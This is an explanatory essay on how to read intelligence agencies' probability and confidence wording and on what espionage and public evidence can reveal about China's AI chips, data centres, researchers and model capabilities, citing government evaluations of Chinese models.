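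The September advisory looks uneven in this way. Tracing disguised accounts through layers of resellers is close to what the NSA does every day, so it would be foolish to dismiss its description of those accounts because government is slow. How much copied data contributed to a Chinese model is a question for machine learning researchers, and in that part of the advisory the agencies say DeepSeek trained its models on American models that did not yet exist.

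## Reading likelihood and confidence language

In the September advisory on distillation, the agencies wrote that Beijing "likely" knew what the companies were doing. In American intelligence assessments, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, a range that readers could not infer from the word's ordinary meaning. Analysts who use it are therefore allowing a 20 to 45 percent chance that the claim is false.

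Assessments may also include a confidence level, such as "moderate confidence", which describes how well supported a judgment is. Journalists often mistake confidence for likelihood, and analysts sometimes do too.

### The seven ranges

ICD 203 gives analysts a fixed list of probability words in two interchangeable sets. ODNI discourages them from mixing the sets, and anyone who does must add a note explaining which terms mean the same thing. Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government describes for the public in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

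| ICD 203 term | Alternative term | Range | Nearest British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
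| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American ranges are narrow at the ends and wide in between. "Very unlikely" can mean a one-in-six chance, the risk of one trigger pull in Russian roulette. "Unlikely" goes up to 45 percent. As a hypothetical example, suppose an estimate judged it unlikely that a Chinese lab was hiding a model better than any American one. The drafters might mean a 40 percent chance, which no sensible government would ignore.

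The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who settles on 22 percent has to round up or down to find a term. The American ranges share endpoints, so 20 percent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Neither problem matters much, since hardly anyone can tell 20 percent from 22 when judging a foreign government's plans. "Realistic possibility" is easier to misread. An American reader might take it for a vague phrase, but in a British paper it means slightly less than an even chance. The UK government says academic research informed its choice of terms and ranges, which are meant to match what an average reader would understand.

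These definitions apply only where someone has adopted them. ICD 203 covers the intelligence community's analytic products but exempts purely law enforcement information. When a senator or a think tank writes "likely," the word may mean any probability above 50 percent. The September advisory is a borderline case, because the directive binds the NSA but not CISA. "Likely" in the advisory probably means the official range, though an outsider can't be sure.

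Many sentences in real assessments use no word from the list. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reprints a note on language that the National Intelligence Council began adding to its estimates in 2005, and it helps with some of these sentences. "We judge" and "we assess" mark a statement as a judgment, not a fact. "Might" means that the drafters couldn't estimate a likelihood, usually because they had too little information. "We cannot rule out" refers to an improbable event that would matter a great deal if it happened, but an advocate can easily quote it as a warning that the event is coming.

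A plain "will" is harder to interpret. ODNI's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025), that year's Annual Threat Assessment, states that China "will face challenges" in making good 7-nanometre chips in large numbers without the most advanced lithography machines. The drafters may have been 99 percent certain of this, or only 80 percent. They also did not specify how severe the challenges would be, which a researcher forecasting China's supply of compute (the processing power for training and running models) would most want to know.

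### How probable, and how well founded

A likelihood term describes how probable an event is, while a confidence level describes the analyst's grounds for the judgment. According to ODNI, those grounds can include the logic of the argument, the amount and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the subject.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses a fair coin to explain the difference between likelihood and confidence. The probability of heads is 50 percent, and most people would say so with high confidence. If the only evidence of a secret Chinese training run were a rumour that a businessman heard from someone he won't name, an analyst might also put the chance that the run exists at 50 percent, but with low confidence.

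Studying the coin longer would leave its estimate at 50 percent, but a single engineer with access to the lab could move the estimate for the training run from 50 percent to 5 or 95. A policymaker who reads "low confidence" therefore learns that the number may soon change, and that it may be worth paying for more collection or delaying a decision.

Some combinations of likelihood and confidence make little sense. In a paper that ODNI (2024) released under the Freedom of Information Act, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which teaches intelligence officers, wrote that an analyst could plausibly have moderate confidence in the judgment that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that it would be nonsensical to have low confidence in the judgment that Sylvania will almost certainly invade. An analyst who puts the likelihood at 95 percent or more is claiming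 that hardly anything still unknown could change the answer, and needs good grounds to claim that.

An analyst can also assign an extreme probability with almost no reporting to support it. For example, an analyst can be almost certain that Luxembourg won't invade France without a spy's report on the question. The Council's definition of high confidence allows for this, because the nature of a question can make a solid judgment possible even when the reporting is thin.

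ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule arose because senior officials complained that such sentences were confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the Council to state the two separately in its own products, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to everyone. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) quotes one such sentence from a 2007 estimate on Iran, in which the drafters judged "with moderate confidence" that Iran "probably would be technically capable" of producing enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in 2010–2015. A hurried reader could take "probably" to mean something less likely because the confidence was only moderate, and so count the same doubt twice.

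The analyst who estimated country X's chip production in the earlier example could easily follow the rule by writing, "Country X will likely make more than two million AI chips next year. We have low confidence in this judgment, because our estimate of the share of chips that work comes from one remark made eight months ago." The second sentence is more useful to the official than the first, and its most useful part is the reason for the low confidence.

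### From "serious possibility" to a common scale

The scale grew out of an embarrassment in 1951. That March, a National Intelligence Estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year as "a serious possibility". Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the planner had assumed. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

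Kent was troubled that the phrase had misled the reader, but he was more shaken to find that the Board's members had agreed on it while holding different opinions. Wording loose enough for everyone to sign can still hide this kind of disagreement among drafters.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table. They abandoned a first version with 11 expressions because their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. The second version had five: almost certain (93 percent, give or take 6), probable (75, give or take 12), chances about even (50, give or take 10), probably not (30, give or take 10) and almost certainly not (7, give or take 5). They kept "possible" for things analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, and banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it.

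Kent also saw that when something important has a 30 percent chance of being true, "unlikely" is the correct word but sounds much more dismissive than the analyst intends. His only remedy was to write a few more words about the possibility. The modern scale has the same problem.

Kent called his opponents the "poets". They thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision and that readers would ignore the definitions anyway. Kent admitted they had a point about readers. The poets won for a long time. According to an editors' note above Kent's essay on the CIA's website, his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

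The best-known story about vague wording comes from the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of CIA-trained Cuban exiles in April 1961. In a report that February, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Friedman and colleagues, drawing on a 1979 history of the invasion, report that the chiefs privately put the chance at about 30 percent. David Gray, the general who wrote the report, said they had expected people to read "fair" as "not too good", but President Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

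The memo could have made a reader optimistic whatever "fair" meant. One paragraph earlier, the chiefs gave "a favorable assessment" of the chance of initial military success and warned that ultimate success would need a sizeable uprising or substantial reinforcements. They were also judging a landing near the town of Trinidad, and the CIA moved the site afterwards. Gray gave his account in 1977, when he was still troubled by the failure. Kennedy would certainly have been better informed by "30 percent", but whether he would have cancelled the invasion is a guess.

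In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using numbers to express likelihood. Its leaders wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages if weather forecasters could. According to Marchio, analysts on selected reports gave a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for their confidence in the sources (A for high, B for medium, C for low). The agency surveyed 750 readers of one report and received 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages, but few liked the letters.

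With a response rate of 17 percent, it is hard to know what the other 622 readers thought. They may have had no opinion or may not have noticed. The agency nonetheless dropped the letters and extended the percentages to every major judgment in those reports. The practice continued until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after that, before it faded. Marchio couldn't find a definitive reason, but the officials who had pushed for it had left. Some analysts worried that percentages made hunches look like measurements, and one recalled that the agency had not consistently tracked whether its judgments came true. Without such a record, nobody could show that events rated at 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time.

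The September 2001 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons revived the question. In 2004 Congress required analysts to express their uncertainty properly, and the Council added its note on language the following year. The 2015 version of ICD 203 tied likelihood terms to percentages for the whole intelligence community, 51 years after Kent's essay.

### What a confidence level is worth

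Confidence levels have not had the same success. ICD 203 mentions "high confidence" as an example but doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, whose information ran to April 2019, found that most agencies had accepted the Council's three levels but disagreed about how to choose between them. The researchers considered the missing definitions the root cause. These agencies all gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered how many assumptions the judgment needed, how hard the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them.

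The Council's definitions are the closest to a standard. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid answer, though the Council warns that such judgments can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but too weak or too poorly corroborated for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

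These definitions let "moderate" cover a wide range of judgments, and the university's researchers mention that most products appear to default to it. They give no count, so this is an informed impression from people who worked with the documents. If it is right, a reader learns little from "moderate confidence." "High" and "low" would be more informative, because an analyst had to depart from the habit to write them.

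Different criteria also make agencies hard to compare. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. The NSA's analysts may have thought the claim less probable or trusted the sources less, or their agency may have set a stricter standard for "high". Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments contained no term from the printed probability scale, so readers had little choice but to treat the confidence levels as rough probabilities.

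The researchers' deeper objection was that the same things determine both measures. Poor sources reduce an analyst's confidence, but they should also move the probability away from 0 and 100 percent, and then it isn't obvious what the confidence level adds. The coin and the rumour suggest that it could show how far the estimate might move, but none of the Council's three definitions mentions this.

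The researchers' paper sets out four options: clearer guidance, a redesigned system, a replacement or no change. ICD 203's section on confidence still has no definitions. Britain has a separate framework for confidence, called Analytical Confidence Ratings, which at least keeps confidence separate from likelihood.

### The CIA's judgment on the origin of COVID-19

On January 25, 2025, the CIA announced that it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the pandemic was "more likely than a natural origin". It added that both remained plausible. CBS News reported that the finding involved no new intelligence. Analysts had re-examined existing material at the Biden administration's request, and John Ratcliffe released the result within days of becoming CIA director.

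The phrase "more likely than" in the CIA's announcement isn't on the ICD 203 scale. It ranks two explanations, and if those are the only two, it means any probability above 50 percent. The analysts might have put the research-related origin at 52 percent or at 75. "Low confidence" means the evidence was poor, so one good report could reverse the ranking. The CIA also put the confidence level and the likelihood in one sentence, which ICD 203 forbids in analytic products, though a spokesperson's statement may not count as one.

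Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, quotes the Daily Mail's version: "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". That headline removed both the uncertainty about the event and the warning about the evidence. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* (2025) made a smaller mistake. It kept the low confidence and quoted the full statement, but changed "more likely than" to "likely origin". On the official scale, that raises the minimum probability from just over 50 percent to 55 percent. It also sounds like a finding about the laboratory alone, when the CIA had only compared two explanations. Fortune (2025) handled the low-confidence rating well, explaining that it suggested "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory" evidence.

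The CIA thought a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, though with low confidence. People who dislike that conclusion can make the opposite mistake and read "low confidence" to mean that the agency thought a laboratory origin improbable.

Two months later, ODNI's 2025 Annual Threat Assessment repeated the judgment but left out the confidence level. It said that agencies had evaluated new information, revisited old reporting and consulted experts, and that these efforts had led the CIA to favour a research-related origin. Someone who read only that document would not learn that the confidence level was low, and would probably assume that new evidence had played a part. The omission matters for AI because the same report contains the intelligence community's public judgments on Chinese AI. If a public judgment has no confidence level, the classified version may well have one.

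CNN (2023) reported that the Energy Department had reached a similar conclusion by February 2023, also with low confidence. Two agencies that lean the same way count for more than one if they used different evidence, but if they relied on the same limited evidence, the second judgment is mostly a check on the first agency's reasoning.

### What readers hear, and what the words lose

Kent's poets doubted that readers would absorb a table of definitions, and later research mostly supports them. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the same 1964 issue of the CIA's journal, reports a survey in which people broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed widely about many other terms.

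The most thorough experiments used sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has its own official scale of probability words. David Budescu and colleagues showed these sentences to volunteers, and by 2014 they had done so in 24 countries. Even with the official definitions in hand, readers tended to interpret the words as closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numbers next to the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Intelligence officials are not ordinary volunteers, but Friedman and colleagues cite these results as a warning that a table of definitions at the front of an estimate won't control how policymakers read the words. Anyone who quotes an assessment can add the numbers too, by writing "likely (55–80 percent)".

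Words could also lose information before anyone reads them, because an analyst who puts the chance of an event at 70 percent and one who puts it at 60 both have to write "likely". Friedman and colleagues measured this loss with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the intelligence community's research agency sponsored. Participants gave percentages on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The 2015 draft of the study used 764,448 forecasts, and the published version used 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions.

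The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its category, then checked how much worse the forecasts became. They scored each forecast by the square of the gap between it and the outcome, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, best 2 percent |
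|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three confidence levels, treated as probabilities | 11.8% | 236% |
| "We assess" or its opposite (two categories) | 31.4% | 562% |

The best forecasters' average percentage losses are very large because their errors were so small to begin with that a modest absolute increase is a large percentage, and because a few questions pull the averages up. Their median losses were 1.7, 55 and 142 percent.

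A calculation shows where such losses come from. Suppose a forecaster gives 97 percent to many events, and 97 in 100 of them happen. The average score is 0.029. ICD 203's "almost certain" has a midpoint of 97 percent, so using that phrase instead of the number leaves the score unchanged. If the forecaster can only write "high confidence", and a reader takes that as the top third of the scale, the midpoint falls to about 83 percent and the score worsens to 0.048. If the forecaster can only write "we assess", the midpoint is 75 percent and the score is 0.078, almost three times as bad as the original.

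So the study is sometimes a better argument for ICD 203 than against it. An average forecaster loses less than 1 percent in accuracy by using the directive's words, provided that the reader knows the ranges. Analysts lose far more when they use a bare "we assess" or let a confidence level stand in for a probability, as in the 2017 judgment on Putin. The researchers didn't test actual readers, though, so any misunderstanding of the words would add to these losses. The forecasts looked 76 days ahead on average, so the tournament can't show whether anyone can usefully distinguish a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent chance in forecasts about Chinese AI in 2030.

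Numbers can also reveal a disagreement. In 2011 the CIA told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When Obama pressed for figures, one CIA official said 95 percent, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. Asked why they differed, Morell said the mistaken estimates on Iraq had made him warier of circumstantial evidence. Obama later wondered whether the percentages had disguised the uncertainty. They did not remove it, but they showed him a disagreement among his advisers that "strong possibility" had concealed, and gave him a reason to ask about it.

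### Two sentences on China's plans for AI

In the March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly has" a broad national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. In the March 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030."

In the 2025 sentence, "almost certainly" applies to the verb "has". The analysts put 95 to 99 percent on the existence of a strategy and gave no probability that it would succeed. Someone could accept their figure and still think China has a 5 percent or a 60 percent chance of overtaking the United States by 2030. The 2026 sentence is also about an aim, so neither sentence can support the claim that American intelligence expects China to win.

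The existence of such a strategy is also fairly easy to establish, since China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The analysts had to infer the aim of displacing the United States, which may be why they did not express certainty.

The qualifier was gone by 2026. The rest of the text gives little reason to believe that the agencies had found proof in the meantime, such as a secret document or a source close to the leadership, though that is possible. ICD 203 tells analysts to say when a major judgment has changed and to explain why, and the 2026 passage on AI does neither. It contains no term from the probability scale, although other parts of the report use "probably" and "almost certainly" freely. Much of it explains to a general reader what AI and advanced chips are. A new drafter with a plainer style would explain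 the change just as well as new intelligence would.

The 2026 text drops the doubt, but the claim may also have become weaker, because a government can have an aim without a worked-out strategy to achieve it.

Press coverage from 2025 shows how easily the word disappears. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn began its report by listing China's attempt to become the top AI power by 2030 as a plain fact, and quoted the sentence with "almost certainly" further down. Its opening paraphrase is very close to what the agencies themselves wrote a year later, and its reporters had no new intelligence. Defense One (2026) compared the two assessments and mentioned the 2025 strategy without the qualifier. Asia Business Daily's *US Intelligence Agencies* went the other way and reported that China had "likely" developed the strategy, which lowers 95–99 percent to 55–80. (The South Korean paper's English version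 may have lost the difference in translation.)

A nearby sentence in the 2025 assessment was reported more accurately. ODNI wrote that the Chinese army "probably plans" to use large language models for purposes such as creating fake news and imitating people. Dawn reported that the army "likely planned" to do so, and "likely" and "probably" are equivalent on the official scale. Here, too, the 55 to 80 percent applies to the plan, not to whether the fake news would fool anyone.

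### When one "likely" depends on another

Arguments about AI usually depend on several things all being true, and probability words mislead most easily in such arguments. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assessment states that a Chinese lab will likely obtain enough chips for a very large training run, and that a lab with those chips will likely produce a model as good as the best American one. Because each step is likely, the outcome sounds likely too, even though it may not be.

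If the two steps are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities, which is between about 30 percent (0.55 × 0.55) and 64 percent (0.80 × 0.80). That could be "unlikely", "roughly even" or "likely". If a third "likely" step is required, that Beijing will let the lab release the model, the range falls to between 17 and 51 percent, most of which is "unlikely" on the scale.

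| Number of independent "likely" steps | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 80% |
| 2 | 30% | 64% |
| 3 | 17% | 51% |

In 1964, Kent noticed that analysts liked to write "we believe it is likely", though "we believe" and "likely" each stood for about 75 percent in his system. Taken literally, the phrase would mean 75 percent of 75 percent, or about 56 percent. Kent knew that the writers only wanted to sound modest, so he advised readers to ignore "we believe" and take the odds from "likely".

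Real steps are often connected. A government that gives a lab scarce chips may also help it hire good engineers, so success at the first step makes success at the second more probable. If two likely steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance of both would equal the chance of one, up to 80 percent. If success at one made the other harder, the chance of both could be as low as 10 percent. A reader should therefore check whether the second "likely" applies only if the first step succeeds. In the chip example it does, because the judgment is about a lab that has the chips, so multiplying the two probabilities is correct even though the steps are connected.

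By the same arithmetic, people who dismiss a danger one route at a time can underestimate it. Suppose a Chinese lab has three independent ways to get the chips it needs: smuggling, renting computers abroad and buying from domestic factories. If each is "unlikely" to be enough, with a 20 to 45 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is between 49 and 83 percent. An analyst could truthfully call each route unlikely in three separate papers even though the lab had roughly even odds or better of getting its chips.

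## Judging what secret collection can reveal about a foreign AI program

The Chinese lab in the last example had three possible ways to get its chips. Someone at the lab knows which of them worked, so a spy could find out. But nobody, even at the lab, knows yet how good the model trained on those chips will be. An agency with excellent sources might count the chips correctly and still be wrong about the model.

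### Secrets and mysteries

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who chaired the National Intelligence Council under President Clinton, distinguished secrets from mysteries in Foreign Affairs in 1994. For Nye, a secret is a fact that a spy could steal or a sensor could pick up, such as how many missiles a country has. A mystery is a question that has no answer yet. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin would be able to control Russian inflation a year later, which no spy could find out because Yeltsin himself didn't know.

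Whether a laboratory will build a model that surpasses humans by 2030 is mostly a mystery. The lab's director may have a private forecast, and an agency might steal it, but it would still be a guess. It might not be a good one, since directors have to sound hopeful to investors and ministries, and some come to believe what they say.

Some secrets do bear on the answer, such as how many chips the lab owns. Suppose an analyst gives the lab a 20 percent chance of success if it has 500,000 chips and a 5 percent chance if it has 50,000, and considers the two counts equally likely. The forecast is then 12.5 percent. If a spy learns the true count, the forecast becomes either 20 or 5 percent. That information is useful and may have taken years to get, but most of the uncertainty remains because it is about whether the lab's methods will work.

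The question also needs a definition before anyone can collect intelligence on it. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, against 22.6 percent for humans, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Red Lines* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. By that test, a Chinese lab's model has already surpassed humans. If the question is whether a model can do everything an AI researcher does, a spy could at least report how much of that work the lab's models do today.

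A mystery can also turn into a secret. Once the lab has trained and tested its model, the results are in somebody's files, and an agency with access to those files knows something outsiders don't. If the model is open-weight, the agency loses most of that advantage on the day of release.

### The parts of a program, from factories to intentions

Agencies see an AI program best where it needs large objects and worst where it consists of ideas.

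| Part of the program | Collection with the best chance | What is likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and factories | Satellite images, sources at suppliers, intercepted orders, dissection of purchased chips | The share of chips that work, and who ends up with them |
| Data centres and power | Satellite images, construction and electricity records | Which chips are inside and what they are computing |
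| Money | Company filings, intercepted bank transfers | Cheap or free computing from the state |
| People | Published papers, human sources, intercepted messages | Which project a researcher is really working on |
| Training methods | A source in the lab, or hacking into it | Ideas that only a few people know |
| Model capability | Direct tests if the weights are public; otherwise a source or hacking | The best unreleased model |
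| Military use | Procurement notices, intercepts, sources in the armed forces | Whether units rely on the model in operations |
| Leaders' intentions | Official texts, and the rare source close to the leadership | What leaders would do in a crisis, which they may not know themselves |

Public sources can reveal some, but not all, of an AI developer's finances. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it has to publish accounts. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, and its market value rose from $7 billion at listing to $65 billion by July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. State support is harder to measure. In the November report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, the chairmen write that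 leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A fund's shareholding usually appears in a filing, but a discount on computing may not appear in any public record, so an agency that could read the supplier's correspondence would have a real advantage. A government that wanted to hide an entire program could pay for it from the ordinary budget of a university or a telephone company.

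### Huawei's disputed chip output

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei, China's leading designer of them, made in 2025 differ by a factor of four, even though chip production should be a good target for intelligence agencies because the factories are few and enormous.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. In September SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, put the year's output at about 800,000. Bloomberg reported the same month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. It also reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line.

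Part of the disagreement is about units. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each 910C chip contains two, so 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 chips. Kessler's figure of 200,000 is for chips and covers a different year, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.6 million.

The origin of the silicon probably matters more. Until late 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Ascend dies for an intermediary, and outside estimates of how many reached Huawei run from about two million to almost three million. Kessler spoke of production capacity. If he meant what Chinese factories could make, and SemiAnalysis counted every chip Huawei could finish with dies from any source, both figures could be about right. This is a guess, because Kessler did not publish his method. But TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dissects chips, confirmed that the stockpile mattered when it opened several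 910Cs in 2025 and found TSMC's silicon in them.

Everyone involved also has a reason to skew the number. Kessler was defending export controls, and a low figure helps his case, though he warned Congress in the same hearing against a false sense of security. Huawei wants to look strong to customers and weak to American regulators. That June, its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that the United States had exaggerated the company's achievements.

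Spying could add the most information about the share of chips that work, the stock of memory and deliveries to particular labs. It would not settle which chip total to use, because that depends on the year being forecast. The number of finished chips, including those made from Taiwanese silicon, is the relevant total for what Chinese labs could train in 2025, but a forecast for 2030 should use what Chinese factories can make, because the stockpile will be long gone by then.

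### What 140 megawatts reveals

Large data centres are even harder to hide than factories. If satellite images and electricity records show a new site drawing about 140 megawatts, anyone can use a few assumptions to estimate how large a model it could train.

Assume that each chip uses 1 kilowatt and that cooling, networking and losses add 40 percent. The site then has 100,000 chips:

100,000 × 1 kW × 1.4 = 140 MW

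Assume next that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at best, and that a training run achieves 40 percent of this in practice. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site supplies about 3 × 10^26 operations:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

This is about three times the threshold in a 2023 American executive order, since revoked. The order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

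The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change in the assumptions | Operations in the run |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| The run lasts 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Half the chips serve customers instead | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Older chips do 3 × 10^14 operations a second for the same power | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Every chip runs at its theoretical best for all 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 |

Even so, the calculation gives a useful upper limit. A run of 10^28 operations would take about eight years at this site, so an analyst could safely rule it out there. But the limit applies only to this one site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that advances in distributed training will let many data centres work as one. Ten 14 MW sites would look much more ordinary from above than one 140 MW site.

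A site's power consumption sets no lower limit on how much AI training happens there, because the site might not be training anything. Scher and Thiergart doubt that an outsider could reliably recognise training from power consumption if a capable government were trying to disguise it. The operator could also run a power line to a half-empty building to make the program look bigger than it is.

An analyst also can't tell from the total what the operations produced. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In 90 days, the site could therefore train one very large model, or about 95 models like V3, most of which might be failed experiments.

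A model can also improve a good deal without a new large training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's August 2026 announcement, which said that GLM-5.3 had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills. Post-training uses chips too, but an imagery analyst watching for the next big base model would have missed GLM-5.3 and would not have learned that it was much better than GLM-5.2 at breaking into computers.

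Companies sometimes reveal a shortage of compute by accident. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. This is decent evidence that Moonshot had few chips to spare for customers, though it may have been reserving others for training.

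### Training methods and the people who know them

A training method can fit in an email. An agency that wants one needs a source in the right team or access to the lab's computers. Even then, it may not recognise what it has stolen, because a method that works looks much like the dozens that failed.

Chinese developers publish a good deal about their methods. Moonshot released a technical report along with Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the later model in the "3T class", or roughly three trillion parameters. Anyone who downloads the weights can check the size and architecture. But the weights don't come with the training data or a record of what failed, and a company can publish an accurate account of its method that leaves out an essential trick.

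Researchers are easier to track than their ideas. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many researchers worldwide matter to frontier development, though the count ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who qualifies. An agency could compile a fairly good list of the Chinese researchers from the names on papers. Meeting them would be harder, since the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A secret project could also leave its researchers' names off papers, or employ them at an unremarkable institute with a misleading name.

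Even a well-placed source may be in the wrong company, because recruitment can take years and the lead among Chinese labs might change hands many times in that period. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but by the following spring it ranked DeepSeek's V4 first. In June Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world, and within about a month Moonshot had a model that did better at hacking tasks.

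### Testing Chinese models directly

Outsiders come closest to matching the agencies when they judge an open-weight model, which they can test for themselves.

For its evaluation of GLM-5.2, dated July 8, 2026, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled, so Z.ai couldn't substitute a different model or see the questions. Before running its own tests, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

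Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent to Opus 4.8's 87 on a well-known public coding test, and 42 to 61 on PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench because developers can prepare for public tests, sometimes unintentionally, when the questions end up in the training data. It may also be wider because PortBench is harder. Either way, a private test is worth having, and it is the part of CAISI's work that an outsider can't repeat.

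Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 at the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Other estimates of China's lag differ. CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with American models on hacking tasks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an estimate for open-weight models, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

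| Estimate | Chinese model | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models | Overall ability | About 4 months |
| CNAS, as summarised by Huxiu | Leading Chinese models | Overall ability | 3 to 12 months |

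UK AISI's range comes from a single model. On short hacking tasks GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026, and on long simulated attacks it matched one from the previous November. Anyone who quotes a lag in months should therefore name the task. (The figures also leave out goals that such tests barely measure. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete along other lines as well.)

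Test results can be less solid than they look. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is based on the few tests that the two agencies could run in July, before Moonshot had released the model's weights. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. TechInformed pointed out that the later steps take more work and expertise, so in practice K3 was less than halfway to finishing. The network also had no defenders, which made the attack easier for every model. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on one exploit-writing test in CAISI's report and 24 percent on the same test in the joint assessment two weeks later, so a three-point difference between two Chinese models would not mean much.

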